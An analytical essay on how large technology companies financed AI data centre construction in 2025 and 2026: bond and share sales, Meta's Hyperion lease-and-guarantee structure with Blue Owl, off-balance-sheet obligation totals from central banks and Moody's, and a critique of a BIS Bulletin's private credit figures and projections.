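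None of these forecasts allows for AI earning much more or less than expected. Epoch AI describes its figures as simple extrapolations that don't model how the new data centres will affect future cash flow. If the centres earn well, operating cash flow will grow faster than 23% and the gap will close sooner. If they earn badly, the companies can cut capex, although they can't easily escape contracts they have already signed.

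### Need or choice

Companies can borrow without being short of cash, and much of the hyperscalers' borrowing began before they ran short. Meta had positive free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the quarter before its $30 billion bond sale. Alphabet had free cash flow of $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when its net borrowing was $29.9 billion.

The companies had reasons to borrow anyway. Singh describes how, in late 2025, the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates and investors were keen to buy bonds while yields were still fairly high. Bloomberg expected Meta's 40-year bond to pay only about 1.4 percentage points more than US government debt. Companies can also deduct interest from taxable profit. In an investor presentation, Alphabet (2026) also called a strong balance sheet a "strategic advantage" in meeting demand for its services, which is a reason to raise money before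 running low.

In September 2026, Meta also seemed to be using outside funding more by choice than need. It had $82.5 billion in cash and securities, more than its $80.9 billion in long-term debt, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Those holdings would cover the shortfall for more than nine years at the third quarter's rate.

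Microsoft is the best evidence against the view that companies borrowed mainly because debt was cheap. If they had, a company with Microsoft's finances should have been among the first to sell bonds, but it had no shortfall and sold none. The companies that borrowed heavily were the ones whose capex was catching up with their operating cash flow. Five companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern better fits companies borrowing because they needed cash, or at least expected to need it, than because cheap debt was available to all of them.

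Buybacks also help show whether cash flow covers the investment, because a company can stop them at any time. Alphabet spent about $15 billion a quarter on its own shares until early 2025, then $5.5 billion in the last quarter of that year and nothing in 2026, according to OpenCapital. Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends in the third quarter of 2026 and bought back no shares. A company that borrows only because borrowing is cheap has no reason to stop buybacks, but Alphabet stopped them and then began selling new shares.

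Both explanations are probably right, but for different periods. In 2025 and early 2026, Alphabet and Meta borrowed before they had to, because terms were good and they could see what they were about to spend. By the third quarter of 2026, neither could pay for its capex out of that quarter's operating cash flow. They could still choose when to raise the money, especially Meta, which has large savings. But they will have to raise it eventually unless their operating cash flow rises or they slow construction.

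### Selling shares instead

Aldasoro and colleagues largely dismissed issuing new shares as an alternative to debt, citing volatility and dilution among other reasons. They wrote that selling stock might be "neither timely nor cost-effective at the current juncture".

Five months later Alphabet launched a share offering and increased it to $84.75 billion. Meta followed in October with a planned share offering of $97.5 billion. The chipmaker Intel also sold shares, and demand exceeded supply in both its offering and Alphabet's, according to Al Bayan's *«ميتا» توسع طرح أسهمها إلى 98 مليار دولار لتمويل طموحات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

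Meta's headline figure needs some unpacking, because little of the money arrives at once:

- $25 billion is ordinary shares sold through forward agreements. Banks sell shares to investors now, and Meta delivers new shares and collects the cash later. In its announcement, Meta (2026) said that it did not expect to receive anything from this part at first.
- $12.5 billion is preferred stock that must convert into ordinary shares, which brings in cash straight away.
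- $60 billion is a planned at-the-market programme, in which a company sells new shares gradually at the going price. Meta has not yet agreed its terms and has warned that it may not go ahead at all.

Meta thus raised $12.5 billion in immediate cash and secured about $25 billion more, and the remaining $60 billion is an intention.

The Bulletin's argument about cost looks weak for a company of this size. Meta priced its ordinary shares at $625, less than 1% below the previous day's close of $630.56, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*. Meta's profit and earnings per share imply that it has about 2.57 billion shares, so the 40 million new ones dilute existing owners by about 1.6%. Raising the whole $97.5 billion at the same price would dilute them by about 6%.

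The comparison with debt is less clear-cut. Leaving out the legal charge, Meta earned $7.40 a share in the third quarter, or $29.60 at an annual rate, which is 4.7% of the $625 share price. For every $100 it raises by selling shares, it gives up about $4.70 a year of its current profit, roughly what it might pay in interest on a bond. But interest is fixed, while the new shareholders' portion grows with profits. Shares will therefore cost Meta more than debt if AI pays off as it hopes, but they leave it with nothing to repay if AI doesn't.

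The larger cost may come from existing investors' reaction. Meta's shares fell by nearly 2% on the day it announced the offering, which took about $30 billion off its market value of about $1.6 trillion. That is more than the ordinary shares will raise, although other news can also move a share price by 2% in a day. The demand was also not entirely independent, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply Meta with chips, expressed interest in up to $5 billion of the ordinary shares, a fifth of that part of the sale.

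The BIS analysis's point about volatility has held up better. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% after its third-quarter results in October, so selling the same number of shares that week would have raised about a tenth less. Meta's shares had fallen by 11% on the day of its bond sale a year earlier. At-the-market programmes partly solve this problem, because a company can pause sales when the price is low. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter.

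The Bulletin's wording was cautious and referred to conditions in January 2026. It may also remain correct for weaker companies, since a heavily indebted company might not get the good terms that Alphabet and Meta did. But the share sales affect its main claim. After accounting for debt and dividends, about $43 billion of Alphabet's financing in the second quarter of 2026 remains, presumably almost all from new shares. With the $12.4 billion from the third quarter, shares brought in about $55 billion by the end of September, compared with net borrowing of $76 billion since January. Debt therefore supplied a little under three-fifths of the money Alphabet raised from outside.

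## Counting obligations that stay off the balance sheet

When Alphabet sells bonds or shares, the money passes through its own accounts. But a company can also agree to rent a data centre while somebody else does the borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues warned that such arrangements may hide leverage, but they didn't estimate how much.

The BIS's March 2026 box on "shadow borrowing" explains how a deal works but gives no total either. Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, whom Bloomberg's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) names as the box's authors, describe the obligations as economically "akin to debt". The credit rating agency Moody's and three central banks have published totals ranging from just under $1 trillion to $4.5 trillion.

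### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, closely follows the pattern that the BIS economists describe. Meta (2025) announced most of the terms in October 2025:

1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, formed a joint venture to build and own the campus. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction.
2. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta took 20%. Each side agreed to cover its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which comes to $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, presumably for work it had already done.
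3. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt privately to the bond investor PIMCO and others. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to Shin, in *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*.
4. Meta agreed to lease the whole campus once construction is complete. The first term is only four years, with options to extend.
5. Meta gave the venture a **residual value guarantee**, a promise about what the campus will be worth when a lease ends. It covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little, Meta pays the venture cash, up to a cap.

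The published amounts don't quite match. Blue Owl's share of the development costs is $21.6 billion, but Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) put the debt alone at $26 billion. Senators wrote in a January 2026 letter to the US Treasury Secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the partners had raised nearly $30 billion, most of it debt. Interest during construction may explain the difference, since the $27 billion covers only development costs.

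That $27 billion also excludes servers, the most expensive part of a data centre. It pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network connections, which makes the long bonds easier to justify. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, from the Swedish outlet Realtid, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) has warned AI debt often outlasts the useful life of the assets it funds, especially advanced chips. Hyperion's bonds are less exposed to that problem than debt like the $32 billion SpaceX raised in November 2026 to fund access to chips.

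### Who owes what if Meta leaves early

Suppose the campus opens in 2029 and Meta decides four years later that it no longer needs the site. Meta owes rent only until the end of the lease term. The venture loses its only tenant and has to find another or sell the campus. It still owes its bondholders the unpaid balance on bonds that fall due about 16 years later.

The guarantee then determines who takes the loss. Meta's announcement doesn't give the formula or the conditions. In a simplified hypothetical case, the venture still owes $24 billion, and Meta has promised to cover the shortfall if the campus is worth less than that.

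| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $0 | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $19 billion | $24 billion | $0 |

The lenders get their money back in all three cases. In the second and third, Blue Owl's funds and Meta lose their stakes, and Meta also pays for the fall in value. Meta can end the lease, but it still bears the risk that nobody else will want the building.

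The lenders could still lose money if Meta failed, if the shortfall exceeded the cap, or if the conditions for payment weren't met. The cap looks high, since Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion, about as much as the whole debt. The guarantee's time limit may matter more. The bonds run for 24 years from late 2025, so they fall due around 2049. If the data centre opens in 2029, the guarantee would end in 2045. For the last four years, the lenders would depend on Meta renewing its lease or on the value of a sixteen-year-old data centre, though the venture may have repaid most of the debt by then.

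Bloomberg reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. They were lending largely on Meta's credit, so "akin to debt" is a fair description of this deal. But unlike an ordinary bond, the deal lets Meta leave and pay nothing if data centres are scarce in 2033 and the campus has kept its value.

### How a lease supports a rated bond

A vehicle that owns one campus and has one tenant would normally be a risky borrower. The lease reduces that risk because lenders can rely on the credit of the company that pays the rent. If that company has an investment-grade rating (rating agencies think it unlikely to default) and also guarantees the value of the building, the vehicle's debt can have investment-grade features too, as the BIS economists note happens in some of these deals. The debt's rating then depends heavily on the tenant, although the tenant isn't the borrower.

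Developers can use the same method without a joint venture. A hyperscaler signs a long lease with a developer, who uses the lease to borrow money for construction. The Federal Reserve described this in the data centre section of its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Such arrangements let strong companies support weaker ones "without having an immediate, direct effect" on the strong companies' balance sheets, according to a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026).

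According to the Fed, in a downturn the largest technology companies may absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, but they could also have much more to lose than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

Because so much of the debt depends on so few tenants, lenders may also be less diversified than they look. According to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped the contracts between AI infrastructure companies as of mid-2026. A lender with loans to ten projects may rely on the same two or three customers for the cash behind all of them. When the researchers modeled a bad outcome for AI, private losses were roughly 30% lower if missed payments were kept from spreading among the key companies. The model doesn't estimate how likely such an outcome is, and the researchers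 found substantial equity cushions on existing exposures.

Eren returned to these structures in Bulletin 140 in October. Their growing use affects the cash flow test in the previous section. When a company leases a data centre, the lease payments reduce its operating cash flow by small amounts over many years instead of adding to its capex. The hyperscalers' capex would have overtaken their operating cash flow sooner if they had built everything themselves.

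### Why the accounts leave out uncommenced leases

In the earlier example, Harbour didn't have to record its lease until the data centre opened, and Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* describes the same US rule. The reasoning is that until then the landlord has delivered nothing and the tenant owes no rent. For the same reason, a buyer doesn't record an order for goods as a liability before delivery.

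The rule made little difference when companies mostly leased finished offices and shops. But a data centre can take years to build, and the developer usually wants a signed lease before starting. A hyperscaler can therefore be committed to decades of rent years before any of it appears on its balance sheet.

On the day the site opens, the tenant works out what the promised rent is worth in today's money and records that amount as a liability, with a matching asset for the right to use the building. Even then, the accounts may not show everything the tenant is likely to pay:

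- The tenant counts only the period it can't cancel, plus any extensions it is reasonably certain to take up.
- It counts a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay.
- It usually lists an operating lease, the ordinary kind of rental, separately from its borrowing, so a simple ratio of debt to assets can miss it.

The first of these could matter for Hyperion. The venture would need about $2 billion a year in rent to repay $26 billion over twenty years at 5% interest. If Meta counted only the first four years, it would record a liability of about $7 billion. The other $19 billion would depend on renewals Meta hasn't promised and a guarantee it doesn't expect to pay.

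Meta also needs to keep the vehicle's own debt out of its accounts. A US company must include a vehicle in its accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's finances and stands to take a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta's 20% stake alone doesn't settle the question. Its guarantee exposes it to losses, and it manages both the construction and the property, so leaving the vehicle out requires judgement about who controls it.

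Meta publishes the total for leases that have not yet begun in the notes to its accounts every quarter, so the senators' claim that this approach "conceals the company's true financial condition" is too strong for the leases, although a reader who looks only at Meta's debt will miss them. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the note for March, lists $182.88 billion of these leases. By the end of June they had reached $278.99 billion, a rise of 53% in three months, and in July Meta signed about $68 billion more, according to BTW Media. The June total and the July leases add up to about $347 billion, the figure given in October by *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*, a Business Times article about how closely creditors now study these notes.

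### Four totals

The published totals cover different companies and count different things. Shaping Tomorrow gives the Moody's figures. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the Fed's report, and Protos and Realtid cover the ECB's. The Bank of England's figure comes from Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

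| Source of the total | Companies | What it counts | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Five largest US hyperscalers | Future rent on data centres, including leases that have begun | End of 2025 | $969 billion, of which $662 billion uncommenced |
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Uncommenced leases, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | Mid-2026 | Over $3 trillion, of which about $1 trillion leases |
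| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments, including data centre rent, cloud computing and chips | Mid-2026 | $4.5 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | "Financial exposure", with no breakdown in Bloomberg's article | Published 26 November 2026 | Over $4 trillion |

A **take-or-pay contract** obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed amount of something, such as computing capacity or electricity, even if the buyer doesn't use it. These contracts and the guarantees make up about two thirds of the Fed's total, and Moody's doesn't count them. This is the main reason the Fed's figure is three times Moody's.

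The Moody's and Fed figures are much closer for uncommenced leases alone. Moody's counted $662 billion at five companies at the end of 2025, which Shaping Tomorrow equates to 113% of their adjusted debt. The Fed counted around $1 trillion at seven companies six months later. Lichtenberg reports more than $1 trillion, while Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) describes the total as "approaching" that amount in the second quarter. Meta's new leases between April and June would account for $96 billion of the increase.

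The gap between the Fed's and the ECB's totals is harder to explain. The only difference between their lists of companies is that the ECB's includes Anthropic, and both totals appear to describe the middle of 2026. If both counted the same kinds of contract, Anthropic alone would have to owe as much as $1.5 trillion. More likely, the ECB includes some kinds that the Fed leaves out. According to Protos, the ECB's total had risen 287% since 2025, which implies that it was about $1.2 trillion that year.

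The Bank of England's number may or may not be close to the ECB's. Bloomberg's article describes hyperscalers as relying on "debt and off-balance-sheet commitments", so the $4 trillion may include ordinary bonds.

Fed Governor Michael Barr used the Fed's $3 trillion total for off-balance-sheet obligations alone. He gave the seven companies' debt separately, as likely to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. But *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest* (Schroeder, 2026), a Reuters report, described the $3 trillion as including debt, and the $3.8 trillion in the Irish Times headline seems to be the sum of the two figures. The Fed warns that the off-balance-sheet figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

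### What a lease is worth today

Discounting means working out how much money a company would need now to cover a payment due later. At 5% interest, it would need about $61 today to pay $100 in ten years, because the $61 would grow to $100 by then. A company's debt is already stated in today's money. If it owes $100 on a bond, its accounts show $100 and leave out future interest. A lease total, by contrast, adds up every future payment, including the part that works like interest.

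The leases that Meta signed in July 2026 make a good example. They come to about $68 billion, start in 2027 and 2028, and run for 18 to 20 years. Treat them as a single lease that starts in January 2028 and lasts 19 years, with equal rent. The rent is then $68 billion / 19 = $3.58 billion a year. If Meta pays in the middle of each year, the first payment falls two years after signing and the last falls twenty years after. At 5%, the present value is:

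*3.58/1.05² + 3.58/1.05³ + … + 3.58/1.05²⁰ = 3.58 × 11.51 ≈ $41 billion*

The promise is therefore worth about 60% of the headline figure. Its present value is $45 billion at a 4% interest rate and $35 billion at 7%. If the rent rises over time, as in many commercial leases, more of the money is due later and the present value is lower. When the site opens in 2028, the payments will be eighteen months closer, so Meta would record a liability of about $44 billion.

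Discounting reduces the value of shorter contracts much less. At a 5% discount rate, five equal payments over the next five years are worth about 89% of their total. If the Fed's $1 trillion of leases resembled Meta's and its $2 trillion of other commitments were mostly five-year contracts, the two would be worth about $2.4 trillion today. This estimate is rough because the $2 trillion includes guarantees, whose value depends on how likely the companies are to pay them.

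### Why the totals are not debt

Even a discounted total would mix very different obligations. A borrower repays money it has already received, while a company that has ordered servers or cloud capacity will get something in return for each payment. At the end of March, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contracts, excluding leases. Most were for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, network equipment and data centres, though they also included consumer hardware such as headsets. When the servers arrive and Meta pays for them, the spending will appear in its capex, so adding the server orders to a capex forecast would count the same servers twice.

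Other promises may never cost anything. Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value", a description that fits the guarantees especially well. Meta has also agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, and will owe less if the provider finds other customers. But Meta would probably have to buy that capacity when demand for AI was weak, which is also when companies that had guaranteed the resale value of chips or buildings would have to pay.

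The totals can also count the same money more than once. For example, an AI lab might promise a cloud company $10 billion over five years. To serve the lab, the cloud company signs a $3 billion lease and orders $5 billion of chips. Their promises add up to $18 billion, but if the lab pays as promised, its $10 billion covers the cloud company's $8 billion. The ECB's total is more prone to this double counting than the Fed's because it includes both Anthropic, a lab that buys computing capacity, and companies that sell it. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI is a real example of promises linked in this way. Neither total includes OpenAI, so its promise to Oracle isn't counted, but whatever Oracle has promised landlords and chipmakers to serve OpenAI is.

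Two companies can report the same contract. If a chipmaker guarantees a cloud company's $3 billion lease, the cloud company reports $3 billion of rent and the chipmaker reports a $3 billion guarantee, although the landlord can collect the money only once. Nvidia often backs other companies' commitments this way. The effect on the Fed's total is probably small, because the obligation is counted twice only when the cloud company is also one of the seven. Adding the Fed's total to the ECB's or the Bank of England's would cause much more double counting, because the totals largely cover the same contracts at the same companies.

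Other problems make the count too low. The lease totals should include only rent that a company has committed to pay, so they would leave out the rent for most of the years Meta may stay at Hyperion. Meta also gives no figure for its agreements to buy renewable energy, which last up to 25 years and set no minimum amount. The central banks' lists leave out OpenAI and the smaller cloud companies, which have much less cash to fall back on.

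A closer estimate is possible for a single company. If all of Meta's $347 billion of uncommenced leases resembled the ones it signed in July, they would be worth about $210 billion today. Together with its $80.9 billion of long-term debt, that makes roughly $290 billion, more than three and a half times the debt alone. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the leases don't start until 2036. The leased buildings would also add to Meta's assets, so its leverage would rise by less than its debt.

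Meta can afford this rent as long as its advertising business stays healthy. The $347 billion is spread over 19 years, which comes to about $18 billion a year, or 14% of Meta's 2026 operating cash flow if the rest of the year matches the first nine months. The purchase contracts are more pressing. About $90 billion of the $237.67 billion total in March was due by the end of 2027, and the total had grown to $349.31 billion by June, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. If AI disappointed, Meta could stop ordering new data centres, but it would still have to pay for these commitments.

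## Measuring lending by private credit funds

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and to some of the vehicles that own data centres. Aldasoro and colleagues count over $200 billion of loans from these funds to AI companies, almost 8% of all private loans outstanding. Two other official figures for 2025 are far higher, at 34% and 44%. All three can be right because they are based on different definitions of the borrowers or different totals.

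### Why a builder might borrow from a fund

Bond investors usually offer the lowest interest rate to a company with a strong credit rating. But they want a fairly standard contract, and changing it later requires many bondholders to agree. Banks know construction lending well, but rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis made some of it less attractive to them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists those rules in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) among the reasons private credit has grown. Private credit funds compete mainly on speed and flexibility.

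Banks also used to have much lower funding costs than private credit funds. *The global drivers of private credit* (Avalos, Doerr and Pinter, 2025) compares banks' funding costs with those of business development companies, American funds that lend mostly to small and mid-sized firms. The banks' advantage has shrunk substantially since 2010, so a fund can now compete more closely with a bank on price.

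Private loans still tend to cost more than bank loans. In Spain, the average private loan runs for 6.7 years at about 5.3% interest, a longer term and a higher rate than a traditional bank loan, according to Bank of Spain figures in Sur in English's *Spain sees fivefold increase in private credit, reaching 33.1 billion euros*.

The extra cost is worth paying if it saves enough time. In the earlier example, Harbour's vehicle borrowed $8 billion to build a data centre that would earn $1 billion a year in rent, or $83 million a month. If a fund charged 1 percentage point more than a bank, the vehicle would pay an extra $80 million a year in interest. If the fund's speed let the centre open one month sooner, the vehicle would collect an extra $83 million in the first year, just enough to cover that year's extra interest.

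Saving one month wouldn't justify paying the extra point for fifteen years, though, so the vehicle would have reason to switch to cheaper debt once the centre was running. Data centre finance often works roughly like this, according to the OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (2026). A group of banks typically provides the construction loan (a syndicated loan), and private credit frequently tops it up so that the developer can put in less of its own money. When the building is finished, the owner often refinances with privately placed bonds or with securities backed by that one property.

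Companies also switch when they can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Moody's Ratings (2026) reported in January that borrowers seeking cheaper financing had been moving back from private lenders to syndicated loans for two years. In Spain and the euro area, 78% of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have bank loans.

A hyperscaler has little reason to borrow directly from a private credit fund. The average AI loan in the Bulletin carries an interest rate about 6 percentage points above a short-term benchmark, while Meta could sell 40-year bonds at roughly 1.4 points above US government debt. The benchmarks differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. A hyperscaler has more reason to use private credit through a separate vehicle, as Meta did for Hyperion.

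### What the PitchBook data show

Outstanding private loans to AI companies grew from almost nothing in the mid-2010s to over $200 billion in 2025. Their share of all outstanding private loans rose from less than 1% to almost 8%. In 2025 alone, funds lent AI companies over $40 billion, compared with about $3 billion in 2010.

Apart from their size, the loans look much like any others:

| | AI companies | Other borrowers |
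|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $169 million | $90 million |
| Share of loans with collateral | 46% | 48% |
| Average maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |

The typical borrower in these data is probably a mid-sized technology company rather than the owner of a big data centre. Fewer than half of the AI loans have collateral, although a data centre is an obvious thing to pledge. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that debt lets a company match its repayments to the long life of the asset, but the owner of a building that lasts twenty years would have to replace a 4.7-year loan about four times. Hyperion's bonds, by contrast, run for about 24 years. The loans are also small. Even the larger average size, $169 million, would cover less than half a day of Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

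The Bulletin describes the funds' exposure as modest. About 20% of private credit funds lend to AI companies, up from 5% in 2010, and these loans make up about 5% of the average fund's lending. This average can hide concentrated exposure. If it includes the 80% of funds with no AI loans, then AI loans make up about 25% of lending, on average, at the funds that do have them.

That 25% is an upper limit. According to the notes to the Bulletin's charts, the 20% includes only funds that made a new AI loan in a given quarter, and other funds may hold older ones. The average for funds with AI loans is therefore between 5% and 25%. Larger funds also seem to lend a greater share to AI than smaller ones, because AI's share of the whole market (8%) is higher than its share at the average fund (5%).

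### Which companies count as "AI firms"

In the Bulletin's cash flow evidence, "AI firms" means the five hyperscalers, but in its loan data the term means companies that PitchBook categorises under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech".

Because PitchBook's categories are probably too broad in one respect and too narrow in another, the $200 billion could overstate lending to companies that work on AI and understate lending for AI infrastructure. A company that sells payroll software over the internet could count as cloud technology without building anything for AI. A vehicle that owns a data centre might count as a property company, or have no category at all, even if its only tenant is a hyperscaler.

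The Bulletin follows two different groups of companies, so it does not show that private credit is replacing the hyperscalers' own cash. Showing that would require following the same companies over time and finding that loans from funds pay for investment that cash flow used to cover.

The amounts also limit how much private credit can have replaced cash flow. The five hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. If all $40 billion in new private loans had gone to them, it would have covered about a tenth of that spending. The OECD counts $122 billion of bonds issued in 2025 by nine large technology companies, the Bulletin's five plus Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent. That is about three times the private lending to all of PitchBook's AI companies.

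Deals like Hyperion, in which outside investors pay for a campus that Meta might otherwise have built with its own money, are better evidence for the claim. The BIS box on shadow borrowing says such vehicles channel "sizeable private credit" into AI infrastructure. But Hyperion is only partly private credit, because much of the money came from bonds. The OECD uses the deal to illustrate how the line between private credit and the bond market is blurring.

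### Why AI's share of new lending looks too low

In a footnote, Aldasoro and colleagues add that the AI share of new loans rose from close to 0% in 2010 to about 4% in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with AI companies' 8% share of outstanding loans. Outstanding loans are what remains of past lending, so if AI companies never received more than 4% of new loans, and their loans last no longer than other borrowers' loans, they can't owe 8% of the total.

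The likeliest explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. The 8% is a share of the money outstanding, but the footnote doesn't specify whether the 4% is a share of the money or of the number of loans. AI loans are nearly twice as large as others, so this matters. Take 100 new loans, four of them to AI companies:

- The four AI loans come to 4 × $169 million = $676 million.
- The other 96 come to 96 × $90 million = $8,640 million.
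- AI's share of the money is 676 / 9,316, or about 7.3%.

That is close to 8%. The amount of new lending also fits this reading better. If $40 billion was 4% of new lending, funds lent $1 trillion in 2025, two-fifths of a market of about $2.5 trillion. Loans last 4.8 years on average, so funds would need to lend only about $520 billion a year to keep the market at that size. If $40 billion was 7.3% of new lending, they lent about $550 billion, which is much more plausible.

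The gap may also exist because AI's share was higher in some earlier years. Lending to AI companies can vary widely from year to year. The OECD, using data from Preqin, another commercial database, puts AI private credit deals at about $42 billion in 2022, less than $9 billion in 2024 and $59 billion in 2025. Both explanations may be partly right, but the difference between counting loans and counting money could alone account for nearly all of the gap.

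The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that AI lending is growing quickly. At $40 billion a year, 4.7 years of lending comes to $188 billion, nearly the whole amount outstanding. Funds therefore seem to have lent about as much in 2025 as in an average year since 2021, which doesn't seem to fit the "rapidly increasing role" in the Bulletin's takeaways. This estimate is rough because the 4.7 years seems to be a simple average across loans. If the biggest loans run for longer, annual lending must have been lower in the past and has grown more since.

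### How AI can also be 34% of deals

The Financial Stability Board reports that AI's share of private credit deals was 34% in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years. It took the 34% from the OECD, which divided the $59 billion of AI deals that year by the $174 billion total for all private credit deals. So the figure is a share of the money in new deals, not of the number of deals or of the loans that funds already hold.

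The amounts lent to AI are fairly similar in the two databases, at $59 billion in Preqin and over $40 billion in PitchBook. Most of the difference between the percentages comes from the total lending used to calculate them. Preqin's $59 billion is 11% of the $550 billion of lending estimated above, and PitchBook's $40 billion is 23% of Preqin's $174 billion total.

Preqin's lending total looks incomplete. According to Preqin, private credit funds managed $1.8 trillion in June 2025, of which 28% was not yet invested, leaving about $1.3 trillion invested. Lending $174 billion a year for 4.8 years would produce only about $840 billion, and Preqin's total for 2024 was $97 billion. Preqin may be missing many ordinary loans whose size neither the lender nor the borrower disclosed. If large AI deals get more publicity, its data would overstate AI's share of lending.

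A few very large deals can also change the result. The OECD attributes the rise in 2025 to bigger AI deals rather than more of them. If Preqin counts the $27 billion of Hyperion bonds as one of these deals, leaving them out would reduce AI's share from 34% to 22%.

### What the 44% covers

In September 2026 the BIS published a study by Doerr, one of the Bulletin's three authors, of a much broader group of borrowers. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) examines how private credit helped pay for the shift towards digital business after 2020. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, technology companies owed private lenders about $22 billion in 2010, or 22% of all private credit, and over $1 trillion by 2025, or 44% of almost $2.5 trillion.

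The report misleadingly introduces these figures as part of the private funding "pouring into AI". Technology companies already owed 22% of private credit in 2010, long before the AI boom. Even if every company in PitchBook's AI categories also counts as a technology company, those categories can account for at most 8 percentage points of the 22-point increase since then. Subscription software companies alone owed 19% of direct loans at the end of 2025, according to the BIS box *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption*, and some of them may also be in PitchBook's cloud category.

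Doerr describes funds lending against cash flows and intangible assets such as software and patents, whereas a data centre loan relies on a building, equipment and a lease.

The table sets out what each percentage measures. The totals in the first two rows are implied by the Bulletin's figures.

| Source | Borrowers | What it measures | Amount | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | PitchBook's AI, big data and cloud companies | Loans outstanding in 2025 | Over $200 billion | About $2.5 trillion | Almost 8% |
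| Aldasoro and colleagues | The same | New loans in 2025 | Over $40 billion | About $550 billion if the share counts loans, $1 trillion if it counts money | About 4% |
| Financial Stability Board, from the OECD | Preqin's AI companies | Value of new deals in 2025 | $59 billion | $174 billion | 34% |
| Doerr | Technology companies | Loans outstanding in 2025 | Over $1 trillion | Almost $2.5 trillion | 44% |

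The 8% figure is the most relevant of these for judging how much AI debt the funds hold, although its definition of AI is loose. The 34% figure better shows where new money went in 2025, but it covers a single year with a few huge deals, so it is a poor guide to what the funds own.

Even the size of the whole market depends on how private credit is defined. The Financial Stability Board uses a narrow definition, direct lending by nonbanks to medium-sized companies, and estimates the market at $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2024. The Bulletin's $200 billion would be 10–13% of that. Broader definitions include loans secured on property, infrastructure or equipment, the kinds most likely to pay for data centres. Moody's Ratings warns that the Preqin fund totals it uses exclude these loans.

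### Checking the projection for 2030

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit to AI companies could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They start from the $200 billion outstanding and assume that it grows in line with AI investment, which they expect to rise by 50–300%.

The lower figure is right, since 50% growth on $200 billion gives $300 billion. But 300% growth would give $800 billion, and the Bulletin's $600 billion is growth of 200%. That figure may come from treating "300% growth" as "three times as much".

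The 50–300% range also doesn't match the 67–150% growth in the Bulletin's own chart. Applying the chart's rates to $200 billion gives about $330–500 billion.

A further problem is that investment is an amount per year, while outstanding loans build up over several years. If funds doubled their new lending, the amount outstanding wouldn't double until the old, smaller loans had been repaid. It makes more sense to assume that new lending, rather than the amount outstanding, grows with investment.

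Suppose new lending starts at $40 billion in 2025 and rises in equal steps to 2030, and each loan stays outstanding for 4.7 years. If lending grows by 150% over that period, funds lend $52, $64, $76, $88 and $100 billion in the five years after 2025, or $380 billion in all. By the end of 2030, borrowers have repaid about $16 billion of the 2026 loans, which leaves $364 billion outstanding. The table repeats the calculation for the other growth rates.

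| Growth by 2030 | Where the rate comes from | Outstanding in 2030 if the existing total grows at this rate | Outstanding in 2030 if new lending grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Low end of the Bulletin's stated range | $300 billion | $247 billion |
| 67% | Low end of its chart | $333 billion | $267 billion |
| 150% | High end of its chart | $500 billion | $364 billion |
| 200% | Rate needed to reach $600 billion | $600 billion | $423 billion |
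| 300% | High end of its stated range | $800 billion | $541 billion |

A better estimate based on the Bulletin's own investment figures would have been about $270–360 billion. The Bulletin's range is still a reasonable guess, but its top half depends on growth rates that the chart doesn't support.

Investment has since grown much faster than the chart projected. By the Bulletin's threefold rule, it rose about 180% between mid-2025 and October 2026. If outstanding private loans had grown at the same rate, they would already be around $560 billion, close to the top of the range for 2030.

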